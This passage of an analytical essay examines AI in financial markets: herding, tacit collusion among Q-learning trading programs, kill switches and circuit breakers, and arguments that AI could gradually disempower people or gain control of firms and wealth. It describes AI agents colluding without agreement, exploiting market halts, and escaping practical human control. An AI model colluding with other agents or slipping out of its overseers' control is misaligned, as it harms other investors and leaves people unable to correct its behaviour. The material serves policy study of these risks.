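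One objection is that traders will leave a crowded strategy as it becomes less profitable. If everyone buys the same underpriced shares, they are no longer underpriced, and the next trader does better by looking elsewhere. Hall answers that traders can instead keep up their returns by borrowing money to make the same trade on a larger scale. He compares this to Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund with Nobel prize winners among its founders. Other firms hired mathematicians to make similar trades. After crises in Asia and Russia, LTCM almost collapsed in 1998, and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate its rescue. This history supports Hall's answer, and it also shows that people can crowd into one strategy without neural networks.

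Val could also be wrong. Hall recalls an experiment in which researchers changed a picture of a panda so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, and a neural network became highly confident that it showed a gibbon. A tiny change in prices might similarly turn a buy signal into a sell signal. A person could see that the picture still showed a panda, but would find it very hard to tell whether a trading signal was a mistake or a real pattern.

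Simulations suggest that how much trading programs coordinate depends on the type of AI they use. Anand and colleagues (2025), whose results Brunnermeier reports, found that programs using Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning, coordinated more than language models, which behaved in varied and unpredictable ways. Related simulations at the European Central Bank suggest the same. This is mildly reassuring about stampedes, since most recent agents run on language models. But unpredictable behaviour brings its own difficulties, and the simulations don't show how similar real firms' instructions will be. Two funds that rent the same model and ask it to limit losses may get similar advice on a bad day.

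The Bank of England is testing the risks AI poses to the financial system, with a focus on "herding", in which traders copy one another or respond alike and so make a sell-off worse (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). In Logos, a project with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, AI agents manage portfolios in a simulated market while researchers look for the design features that cause herding. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, suggests in *Agents of change* (2026) that such work could also test whether firms could build public aims, such as a stable market, into their agents' goals.

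Savers can herd as well as traders. If a million savers each keep 5,000 pounds at a bank, and each has an agent that moves the money at the first sign of trouble, 5 billion pounds could leave within minutes of a false rumour. Without agents, many of those savers would never have got round to moving their money. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee has a similar concern about deposits and investments, and that the harm could arise even if every agent worked as intended.

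### Collusion without an agreement

Val loses money in a sudden upheaval, but Hall also imagines a network called Flo, which profits from predicting other traders. If Flo made most of its money in unstable markets, it might learn to make a shock worse. Nobody would see this tendency on ordinary days. Several programs like Flo might also learn to keep their joint profits high without any agreement or communication, which economists call tacit collusion.

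Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji tested for this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2024). They simulated a market in which several programs know more than everyone else about what an asset is worth. Each uses Q-learning. It keeps an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of how much profit it will make in the long run if it places order $a$ in situation $s$. After each trade it updates the estimate:

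$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $r$ is the profit just made, $s'$ is the new situation, $\delta$ is the weight on future profits, and $\eta$ sets how much one result can change the estimate. The program usually places the order with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random. Nobody programs it to cooperate or tells it that it has competitors.

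A simplified example shows what the programs have to gain. Two of them know that a share priced at 100 dollars is worth 112, and every thousand shares they buy raises the price by a dollar:

| Each program buys | Price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 shares | $108 | $16,000 |
| 3,000 shares | $106 | $18,000 |

If they compete, each buys 4,000, because neither can then earn more by changing only its own order. Both would earn more if each bought 3,000. But either could then raise its profit to 20,250 dollars by buying 4,500 while the other still buys 3,000, so they normally don't keep to the smaller orders.

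Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that the programs could learn restraint anyway, in either of two ways. When random orders from other traders have little effect on the price, the programs learn to treat the price as a signal. In the example, a price above 106 dollars would be a sign that one of them had bought too much, and both would go back to buying 4,000 for a while. The program that cheats gains 2,250 dollars once and then loses 2,000 in each round of competition, so two rounds are enough to make cheating unprofitable.

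When random orders move the price a lot, the programs can no longer use it to detect who cheated, and a flaw in how they learn makes them cautious. A random price movement of 3 dollars changes the profit on 4,000 shares by 12,000 dollars, but the profit on 3,000 shares by only 9,000. Large orders therefore produce more very bad results. After a few of these, a program's profit estimate for large orders is so low that it rarely places one, so it seldom gets the results that would correct the estimate. If an order size does well by chance, the program keeps using it and soon corrects the estimate. Programs with the same design share this bias, so they all trade too little, though none is punishing another.

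Hall reports that in some settings the programs earned almost as much as a full cartel, while prices reflected less information and it became harder for others to trade. In the example, the price closes 8 dollars of the 12-dollar gap between the old price and the true value under competition but only 6 under collusion, so it reflects less of the available information.

The programs had far longer to learn than most real ones would, because the simulated market repeats until their behaviour settles. In a real market, conditions change and new firms can enter. Brunnermeier also warns of programs that jointly push up a price and then sell to whoever follows, which would be much riskier for the programs than the restraint seen in the simulation.

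The collusion also serves the goal the firms' owners set, since it earns them more profit at the expense of other investors. The owners could order their programs to trade more aggressively, but they have no reason to. Regulators have less power to intervene, because competition law usually requires an agreement and there isn't one. The collusion is therefore better evidence that the public could lose control to the owners of software than that the owners could lose control to their programs.

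Brunnermeier suggests holding firms liable for collusive results unless they prove their innocence. He also suggests frequent batch auctions, which collect orders for a short time and fill them all at one price. These auctions would make it harder to detect which program had stopped colluding, and would slow retaliation. That might work against programs that sustain collusion through punishment, but it would do nothing about programs that are all overly cautious because they share a learning flaw. His proposal to require a variety of designs looks more promising for that second problem.

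### Prices that people cannot read

Even honest competition between programs might make prices less useful to people. Suppose a grain trader knows from experience that the price of wheat rises by 1 per cent for every million tonnes that other traders expect the harvest to lose. If the price rises by 2 per cent, she can infer that they expect a loss of about two million tonnes. But if programs do most of the trading and nobody knows how they turn news into orders, the price might rise by anywhere from 0.5 to 4 per cent for each million tonnes. The same 2 per cent rise could then mean a loss of half a million tonnes or of four million, or it could mean that the programs were reacting to one another and no loss was expected.

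Brunnermeier thinks people would then be less willing to steady the market. Someone who can't tell why an asset's price has fallen doesn't know whether the asset is a bargain. Even if she is right that the price is too low, programs might push it lower before it recovers, and she may not be able to wait that long.

Hall expects networks like Val to bring prices closer to true values. This is compatible with Brunnermeier's claim, because a price can be accurate without showing why it moved. The users of tin in Hayek's example respond correctly to a higher price without knowing why it rose, so an accurate but unreadable price would serve them well. The grain trader might also estimate the new relation between harvests and prices from recent data, without understanding any program. Brunnermeier's claim is strong only if the programs change their behaviour faster than people can measure it, and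 he offers no evidence that they do. He presents the claim as a scenario to prepare for.

A central bank especially needs to know why markets move. If long-term interest rates rise because investors expect inflation, it should probably raise its own rate. If they rise because indebted funds are dumping bonds, a higher rate would cause more dumping. The central bank has to work out the cause from market prices that partly reflect investors' guesses about its next decision.

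Traders' programs can study every speech and every set of minutes the central bank has published. Brunnermeier thinks asymmetric understanding matters most here, because traders would understand the central bank better than it understood them. He thinks the bank would still be at a disadvantage even if it had its own AI tools.

He is particularly worried about what he calls financial dominance, in which a central bank can't raise interest rates for fear of causing a financial crisis. Suppose a small increase would on its own take 1 per cent off bond prices, but the funds holding the bonds are those in the last row of the first table. Prices would then fall by 15 per cent, so the central bank leaves its rate alone. Funds that foresee this regard bonds as safer and borrow more to buy them, which makes the central bank even less able to act. Programs could find and exploit this weakness together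 without agreeing to.

Vague public statements would offer little protection, because programs could detect a pattern in the bank's actions. Brunnermeier concludes that the bank could remain unpredictable only by acting at random within limits announced beforehand. For instance, a bank might say that it will support a market after a fall of between 10 and 20 per cent, and let a lottery decide the exact point. He also suggests that central banks might bypass the market, for example by trading long-term bonds themselves.

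Unelected officials would find it hard to defend a lottery to people who had lost their savings. As Brunnermeier recognises, the threat of a crisis works only if the system is fragile, so making it sturdier would help too. Suppose the funds in the example had 20 dollars of equity for every 100 dollars of assets and could hold assets worth at most five times their equity. The same 1 per cent shock would then cause a total fall of less than 4 per cent, even in the thinnest market, so the central bank could raise its rate without having to outwit the funds.

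### Circuit breakers, kill switches and separate markets

A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move too far too fast. The five-second pause in Chicago worked this way. US share markets also had a market-wide circuit breaker in 2010, but it didn't trigger because it required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell by about 9. Regulators later tightened the rule, so that trading now halts for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent, and again at 13 per cent, and stops for the day at 20 per cent. Individual shares have their own limits.

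A halt gives people time to find out what is happening and decide whether to buy. It can also make matters worse, because traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins, which economists call the magnet effect. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. On 7 January the market closed less than half an hour after opening, and the authorities suspended the rule that evening. Small investors did much of the trading in China, so the effect doesn't depend on programs, but Brunnermeier fears that programs would learn to exploit halts. They might set one off to lock out a rival, or position themselves to profit when trading restarts.

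A kill switch would be more drastic. Breeden has asked whether authorities need safeguards "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that could limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She raised this as a research question and did not propose a design. Hall also wants each firm to have a kill switch for its own trading program, which is a much safer idea than a market-wide switch. Knight Capital's router was sending unwanted orders, so stopping it would have left the market better off.

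Switching off every trading program while leaving the market open can make prices fall further, because programs make most of the offers to buy. Suppose traders are offering to buy $100 million of a company's shares within 1 per cent of the current price, and programs account for $90 million of that. A pension fund can sell $30 million of the shares without pushing the price down by more than 1 per cent. If the authorities switch off the programs, only $10 million of offers remain, and the same sale drives the price down much further. A circuit breaker avoids this because it stops selling as well as buying.

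The switch could also stop programs in the middle of a trade. A program might have bought 50 million dollars of shares and be about to sell futures of the same value to protect against a fall in prices. If it stopped between the two steps, its owner would be exposed to the crash that the authorities were trying to contain, and lenders might demand more collateral just as selling became difficult.

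The flash crash gave some idea of what happens when many firms' programs stop trading shares at once. Each firm was sensibly protecting itself, but together they left some sellers with only stub quotes. Brunnermeier calls the kill switch partly an illusion for this reason. An authority could have the legal power and technical means to use it but be afraid to do so.

His remedy is to divide the market beforehand. People would trade slowly and simply in one venue, and programs would trade fast in another. If something went wrong in the fast venue, regulators could shut it and let essential trades move to the slow one. He likens this to the watertight compartments of a ship. In ordinary times, investors would get worse prices because buyers and sellers would be split between two markets.

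That cost might defeat the plan. Unless regulators forced some trades into the slow venue, most people would trade wherever prices were better, and the slow venue would be nearly empty when the emergency came. Separating the venues also wouldn't stop a fall in prices from spreading between them. In 2010 the futures and the shares traded in different cities under different rules, but the fall spread between them within seconds because traders could buy in one market and sell in the other. A slow venue that held only a few auctions a day would resist this better, but people would still look at the fast venue's prices before placing their orders. The slow venue would be more useful for trading after the fast market had closed than for protection while that market was still falling.

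### The crises that people caused

People have caused far worse crises than programs have. The flash crash was over in half an hour, while the crisis of 2008 put millions of people out of work. Its main causes were human decisions. Lenders made mortgages that borrowers couldn't repay, banks packaged them into securities and borrowed heavily to hold them, and rating agencies declared them safe. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded in 2011 that the crisis was the result of human action and inaction, "not of Mother Nature or computer models gone haywire".

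The 2008 financial crisis is strong evidence that human control alone would not make markets safe. Computer models played a part, since the rating agencies used them to judge mortgage securities, but people chose the assumptions and had reasons to like the answers. Forced selling then spread the losses, and would have done so whether people or programs had placed the orders.

But the comparison is little help in judging how dangerous automated markets would be, because programs had not taken over the decisions that mattered most in 2008, and they still haven't. In October 2025 Hall told members of Parliament that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In 2026 the Bank told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly".

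The Bank's warnings have since become more pointed. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall warned in November 2026 that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Later that month the Bank of England wrote that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control single agents and groups of agents. The Financial Policy Committee still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, but wants safeguards to grow with the agents' authority, according to Business Quarter. In the October survey, 46 per cent of the firms that answered in full had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy. These figures cover every kind of work, so they don't show how many agents trade.

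Nobody was in control during the 2008 crisis either. More automated trading could make such crises faster and perhaps more frequent, but it would not by itself give a program control of the economy.

Regulators should worry most about a fast crash among heavily indebted firms. Share prices could recover in 2010 because few people had reason to think the companies were worth less than they had been at lunchtime, and most owners still had their shares. But the funds in the last row of the first table would have sold most of their assets on the way down, so most of their equity would be gone even if the price returned to its old level an hour later.

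## Whether delegation can be taken back, and who holds power if it cannot

People soon repaired most of the damage from the flash crash. P4 predicts losses of control that would be harder to repair. For that to happen, many separate decisions to delegate would have to add up to an arrangement that people couldn't leave even if most of them wanted to.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the most developed argument that this could happen. They think people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human work and judgement in many small steps. No AI system has to seek power or deceive anyone along the way. The economic part of the argument has three premises:

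- The economy has served people partly because it needed their work and judgement.
- AI removes that need.
- Competition punishes firms and countries that go on relying on people anyway.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the economy would respond less and less to what people want, and that people would gradually lose the means to correct it.

### What the economy needs people for

A factory that needs workers has to pay them, and their spending gives other firms a reason to make what workers want. Governments similarly need healthy, educated taxpayers. Voting and consumer choice also keep institutions roughly in line with people's interests, but Kulveit and colleagues think much of the pressure to serve those interests comes from institutions' dependence on human labour. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile of the problem by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, concedes that economies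 and governments also produce wars and pollution. On balance, though, people have become richer and far more numerous, and they live longer.

If AI does the work more cheaply, a strike no longer stops the factory, and people without wages have little influence on what the factory makes. A firm that keeps its staff out of loyalty has higher costs than its rivals, as in the two-lender game. 80,000 Hours imagines a board that overrules its AI's advice, and the share price plummets because the AI had a much better strategy. The directors would still have the right to overrule the AI, but they would probably be more reluctant to use it.

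Most of this argument concerns labour. Wages make up more than half of national income in most rich countries, and only a small part of them goes to people who work in finance. If programs made every financial decision but people still did all other work, firms would still need people, and the second premise would be false. Finance is relevant because Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to take over investment decisions, which determine what gets built. These decisions matter most if the labour part of the argument is right, because ownership would then be people's main remaining influence on the economy.

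Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may become much richer but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first could lead to the second. If people's incomes rose tenfold but automated firms bid up the price of land and energy twentyfold, people could afford half as much of either.

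A relative decline in human influence may not be bad in itself. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's (2025) forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that the aristocracy lost influence during the Industrial Revolution and that hardly anyone regrets it. But those who gained from that change were other humans, and the aristocrats' descendants could join them. Whether a similar shift of influence to AI would be acceptable depends partly on whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, which nobody knows.

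Another objection is that the process might stall. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose their place. The criticism has some merit because AI companies need investors, electricity and customers, and a society in which most people had lost their incomes might supply less of all three. But an interruption might only delay the process.

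### Whether owners stay in charge

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, finds the argument for economic disempowerment unconvincing because people who lost their wages could live on what they own. He argues that if AI systems don't earn wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems do earn wages, competition may drive these down to the cost of the computing they run on, since anyone can make more copies, leaving the systems nothing to save. People who knew nothing about investment could have an AI invest for them, much as people use venture capital funds today.

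Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people might own enough to matter. He expects great concentration of economic power among humans, which would be the second of the three outcomes, control by the owners of the software. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on the economist Philip Trammell's newsletter, gives a reason to expect such concentration. More of the returns on new technology now go to investors in private companies. For example, the essay notes that the sultan of Oman could buy shares in xAI directly, while an ordinary saver couldn't do so through an American retirement account.

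Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) disputes that owners would keep their position. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most of the capital and ran the governments. Although industry needed enormous investment, they lost their dominance within a century or two, even in countries where the change was peaceful. Most of the growth was in new industries, and new firms captured much of it. Investing across the whole economy is difficult in such a period because the firms that will grow most may not exist yet or may not need outside money.

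Millidge adds that even a small leak of value to newcomers eventually dilutes the original owners. Suppose people own everything at first and the economy then doubles in size again and again. In each doubling, a fraction $\ell$ of the gains on people's capital leaks to AI systems, which can keep and reinvest it. After $n$ doublings, people own a share

$$s_n=\left(1-\frac{\ell}{2}\right)^n$$

of all wealth. Ten doublings make the economy 1,024 times as large:

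| Part of people's gains that leaks | People's share of all wealth | People's wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 974 times |
| 10% | 60% | 613 times |
| 50% | 6% | 58 times |

Millidge calls it essentially impossible for the original owners of capital to keep their position unless they capture all the new value. That is true if growth never ends, but owners who captured 99 per cent of new value would still own nearly everything after the economy had grown a thousandfold. He thinks the owners of existing capital probably capture less than half of new value today, and at that rate their share would fall much faster. But the newcomers who capture the rest today are human founders and employees, and the law lets them keep what they earn. AI systems would need a comparable way to keep their earnings. Davidson doesn't see why competition would provide one, because a person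 can let an AI make as much money as possible without supervision and still own the proceeds.

Millidge also argues that AI systems could gain control of companies without owning anything. Shareholders already have little control over the companies they own, because managers know far more about the business and care more about each decision. The gap between owners and managers would be much wider with AI managers in fast-growing industries that no human investor understood, and people might remain the nominal owners long after they had lost practical power.

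However, owners can discipline a business without understanding what it does. A saver can compare two funds' returns and move her money to the better one without knowing what either holds. This protects her income well enough if the funds report their returns honestly. It gives her much less say over what the economy does, because a 9 per cent return doesn't show her whether the firms she owns spent the year building hospitals or selling mining robots to one another. So ownership is a good reply to the fear that people would become poor, at least for those who own something, but a weak reply to the fear that they would stop directing the economy.

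Kulveit made a similar point in reply to Davidson, using the example of the British tax office. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs descends from bodies that have collected customs duties since about the thirteenth century. Kings once had a large say in those duties and could spend the money, but today the office collects taxes in the king's name and he has no say in them. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power gradually and peacefully. Parliament beheaded Charles I and deposed James II, and later monarchs gave way partly because they remembered this. The objection is fair, but it doesn't account for every power the monarchy lost. Since 1708, no British monarch has refused to approve a bill passed by Parliament, although no law has ever removed the power to refuse.

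### Whether states can change the rules

Even if AI systems did earn and save money, Davidson says, governments could easily tax their income at more than 50 per cent and give the proceeds to people. He also suggests that the state could give everyone a sum from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the interest, so that they would not have to rely on the state for ever. With 200,000 dollars each and a return of 5 per cent, people would have 10,000 dollars a year without further redistribution.

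Kulveit answers that this makes people depend more on the state just as its own reasons to serve them are weakening. Property rights exist because states enforce them, and a later government could seize the 200,000 dollars. Davidson asked why this dependence would matter more than it does now, when states already protect everyone's property. Another participant replied that someone who loses her savings today can still work, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Most people would be in the pensioner's position, without wages to fall back on.

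Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital* points out that plans to tax capital assume a functioning human government whose taxes get paid. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government that depended on AI taxes with states that depend on oil, which need their citizens' work less and so have less reason to look after them. The paper claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Oil money has made many Saudis comfortable but given them very little say in how the country is run. The comparison therefore works better as a warning about citizens' political influence than about their living standards.

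Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy, probably because it was one long before it found the oil. This supports the paper's main recommendation to pass taxes on AI while governments still depend on their citizens. But the economist Brian Albrecht argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that taxing capital hurts workers as long as labour still matters, because workers are more productive when firms invest. He also doubts that labour's share of income will ever reach zero. A legislature could partly address both concerns by passing a tax now that takes effect only if wages fall below, say, 40 per cent of national income, although a future legislature could repeal it.

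More broadly, Davidson replies that people can deal with these problems as they appear. A coup might succeed before anyone understood what was happening, but gradual disempowerment would be visible for years, during which people would learn more about it and have better AI tools. When he argues the other side, he admits that people might come to believe that nothing was wrong, or that AI systems deserved the resources they were taking. He still finds the scenario hard to believe if the AI systems are well aligned, meaning they reliably do what people want. He guesses that disempowerment of all humans by such systems is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

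He also questions whether handing over decisions is a loss. He argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that a well-aligned AI could pursue their aims better than they would, so delegating to it might increase their effective control of events. Aghion and Tirole's model partly supports him, because a superior loses nothing by following a subordinate whose interests match hers perfectly. But she has to know that they match, and she checks less as the match improves. If the subordinate were a program and an update made the match worse, she might not find out for some time.

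Kulveit asks whom the AI would be aligned to. A bank's system might serve the bank while its chief executive approved recommendations he couldn't judge, and the bank's customers couldn't expect the system to serve their interests. Davidson sees no reason why the people in charge wouldn't notice and adjust the system's goals, especially with truthful AI advisers to warn them. That seems right for a single bank, but it's less reassuring if the executive understands the warning and competition keeps him from acting on it, in which case nobody would be in control.

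### Taking back bank capital from the models

Past cases are part of the evidence on whether people can respond in time. In one large case, bank regulators delegated a decision to models and later took some of it back.

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with their owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Riskier lending requires more capital. Under the standard method, regulators publish a weight for each kind of loan, so a 100-dollar loan with a weight of 50 per cent counts as 50 dollars of risk-weighted assets. The basic minimum is capital equal to 8 per cent of a bank's total risk-weighted assets. In 2004 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, agreed to let large banks calculate the weights for credit risk with their own models, once a supervisor had approved the models.

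The banks' models produced results that varied too much. In 2013 the committee reported that when large banks assessed the same borrowers, differences between their models could move a reported capital ratio of 10 per cent up or down by as much as 2 percentage points. In a study of German loans, the economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig found that banks using their own models systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain.

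In December 2017 the committee agreed on an output floor, which limits how far a bank's models can lower its requirement:

$$R=\max\left(R_{\text{models}},\ 0.725\times R_{\text{standard}}\right)$$

where $R$ stands for total risk-weighted assets. Suppose a bank has 100 billion dollars of them by the standard method and only 50 billion by its own models. At 8 per cent, it would need 4 billion dollars of capital according to the models. The floor raises its risk-weighted assets to 72.5 billion and its required capital to 5.8 billion. A bank whose models produced 80 billion would notice no difference. The same reforms abolished banks' own models for operational risk, such as fraud and computer failures, so in that area the regulators took the whole decision back.

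The floor is still not fully in force. The committee planned to phase it in by 2027 but postponed this by a year during the pandemic. In the European Union it started at 50 per cent in January 2025 and is due to reach 72.5 per cent in 2030, with some concessions for another two years. Britain plans to phase it in between January 2027 and 2030. Canada had reached 67.5 per cent when its regulator postponed further increases indefinitely in February 2025, because it wasn't clear when other countries would follow. The United States has a separate, stricter floor under a 2010 law, which holds its largest banks to the standard requirement in full.

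The reversal was possible mainly because smaller banks had never stopped using the standard method, which anyone can apply with a table and a calculator. Regulators could also impose the change on many competing banks at once, so no bank had to give up its models while its rivals kept theirs. Canada's decision shows the limits of that power, because regulators worry about putting their own country's banks at a disadvantage.

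The floor also makes a bank whose loans really are safe hold capital against risks it doesn't face, which may tempt the bank to make riskier loans that carry the same standard weight. The full floor will apply in Europe about 26 years after the decision to trust the models, which is slow given that regulators could see and measure the problem.

Regulators had lost control to the banks, which chose their models and profited from low estimates of risk. Bank lobbyists resisted the change, and the software played no part in that resistance. This record should also make regulators careful about Brunnermeier's proposal that supervisors vet the AI models used in finance, with the internal-models approach of 2004 as the template. Supervisors approved the banks' models under that approach too, and needed a crude formula to protect themselves from the results.

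### The DAO

Ethereum is a network of computers that keep a shared record of who owns its currency, ether. The network also runs programs that can hold ether and pay it out according to their code. In spring 2016 thousands of people put ether worth about 150 million dollars into one such program, an investment fund called The DAO (short for "decentralised autonomous organisation"). Investors were to vote on proposals, and the program would pay for those that passed. No manager had the power to spend the fund's money. Many supporters of such programs believed that people should not override what the code did.

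On 17 June an attacker began to drain the fund. Investors could leave with their share, but the fund's program sent the money before it reduced the investor's recorded balance. The attacker wrote a program that requested another payment each time it received one, and the fund kept paying because it still showed the old balance. In total, the attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than 50 million dollars.

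Nobody could cancel those payments within the program's rules. But the rules also kept the attacker from withdrawing the ether for several weeks, and Ethereum's developers used the time to write a new version of the network's software. The new version moved the fund's ether to a new program from which investors could reclaim their money. The people who ran the network's computers could refuse the update, but most installed it, and it took effect on 20 July.

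Some refused because they thought a record that people could rewrite was worth very little. They kept the old version running, and it still exists as Ethereum Classic. The rescue therefore split the network and its currency in two, and the attacker kept the money on the old version. Voters in an advisory vote had heavily favoured the change, but they held only about a twentieth of all ether.

The reversal depended on conditions that may not recur. The fund held about a seventh of all ether, so many people had a stake in the outcome, and the network was only a year old. In November 2017, a user accidentally destroyed code that hundreds of digital wallets relied on, freezing about 500,000 ether, worth about $150 million. A proposal to release it through another software change lost an advisory vote in 2018, and the ether is still frozen. By then, more businesses depended on the network, and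 another split would have hurt them.

This is a small example of what P4 predicts. The second reversal was technically no harder than the first, but people had built so much on the system that they no longer thought a reversal was worth the disruption. Only the frozen ether was lost, though, and the program that froze it gained nothing.

In both cases, people could read the rules, and neither the capital models nor the Ethereum programs adapted to attempts to change them. The cases are therefore little evidence of how hard it would be to take decisions back from a system that anticipated its overseers' actions.

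### Dependence on a few suppliers

Regulators could return to the standard method because banks were still using it. Brunnermeier worries about cases where the fallback has disappeared, as cash could. Dependence also tends to deepen, because it erodes the knowledge people would need to reduce it.

Private firms have little reason to preserve a fallback they hope never to use. A bank that kept a network of cash machines for emergencies would bear all the cost, while its competitors' customers would use the machines too. Brunnermeier notes that this job often falls to the state, and several central banks maintain emergency supplies of cash. A similar public programme for automated finance might pay lenders to keep some human underwriters practising.

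He thinks the problem becomes much worse if the dependence is on a few firms: "Concentration of power squares it." When many suppliers compete, a bank whose AI provider fails or raises its prices can move to another. When there are only one or two, their prices, terms and breakdowns affect every customer at once. In the Cambridge survey, many of the firms that used OpenAI's models also used other companies' models, so they could presumably switch some of their work.

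A supplier's power depends largely on how much it costs a customer to switch. Suppose a bank would have to spend 20 million dollars to install and test a different model, which it would then use for five years. Its present supplier can overcharge it by almost 4 million dollars a year before the bank gains by leaving. If common technical standards cut the switching cost to 5 million, the supplier can overcharge by only about 1 million a year. Brunnermeier therefore wants early rules to keep switching cheap, both between suppliers and back to older models.

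He is as concerned about politics as about prices. A government may have the legal power to regulate a dominant supplier but struggle to use it, because the supplier can lobby and influence votes. He recalls how long regulators took to catch up with the railways. If the supplier is foreign and no domestic substitute exists, a state might be unable to enforce its own rules. It could threaten a fine, but it couldn't ban the product without stopping its own banks from operating.

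Brunnermeier also gives evidence that such power may not last. DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in mid-2026 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. A bank that has done so can keep using its copy even if the developer closes or withdraws the model. This limits the suppliers' power, but a flaw in a widely copied model would still affect everyone who used it.

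He proposes that central banks test for this directly. Central banks already use regular stress tests to check whether banks could survive a recession or a fall in house prices. They would add a scenario in which a widely used AI model suddenly fails or disappears, and check whether banks could switch to a rival or an older version and keep their essential services running. Repeating this test every few years would also show whether dependence was growing, which would be better evidence for or against P4 than any survey of how many firms use AI.

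If suppliers did gain lasting power in this way, it would belong to their owners and directors rather than to the software, and those people are subject to law.

### Software as an owner

The most alarming versions of the argument also require that AI systems be able to keep the wealth they accumulate. Kulveit and colleagues consider the possibility of AI systems that "own themselves". No country currently recognises a program as a legal person that can own property. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for advanced robots, but no such status was created. The American states of Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against legal personhood for AI.

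A program can still hold money in practice. The DAO held $150 million worth of ether, which people could spend only as the code allowed. When such an organisation ends up in court, though, judges tend to look for the people behind it. In 2023 a US federal judge ruled that Ooki DAO, whose token holders voted on how to run a trading platform, was an unincorporated association, and ordered it to pay a penalty of $643,542.

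The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law already allows a program to control a company that has no human members. A person sets up a limited liability company, writes an agreement that requires it to follow a program's decisions, and then resigns as its only member. The company is a legal person, so it can own property and sign contracts, and only the program directs it. Many states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, so Bayern proposes setting up two companies, each of which is the other's only member. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this arrangement, and it is largely untested.

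In 2021, Wyoming let organisations like The DAO register as limited liability companies and be run by algorithm. As passed, the law required that people be able to update the underlying programs, which addresses the difficulty The DAO's investors had faced.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI systems would run and people would own, partly to establish who is liable when an AI agent does harm, since a victim could sue the company. The paper addresses the objection that such companies would speed up gradual disempowerment. It argues that AI will become a larger part of the economy in any case, that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, and that owners would not want the company's assets spent on the AI's private aims. Davidson similarly says that, without strong evidence that an AI is deeply aligned, he would want any company it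 ran to ultimately have a human owner.

Such a requirement would, at least on paper, block the leak in Millidge's argument. Whatever an AI earned would belong to somebody, so the bottom row of the table would describe a transfer of wealth from some people to others. The requirement would do less about real authority, because an owner who can't judge the AI's decisions might just collect the dividends.

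The law also already allows large fortunes that no human being owns. The foundation that controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk has no shareholders, only a written purpose and a board of people who are supposed to pursue it. If such a board handed its investments to an AI system and approved every recommendation, software would direct a fortune with no human owner, without any change to property law. The legal safeguard is the requirement for a human board, which works only to the extent that its members are able and willing to refuse the system's recommendations.
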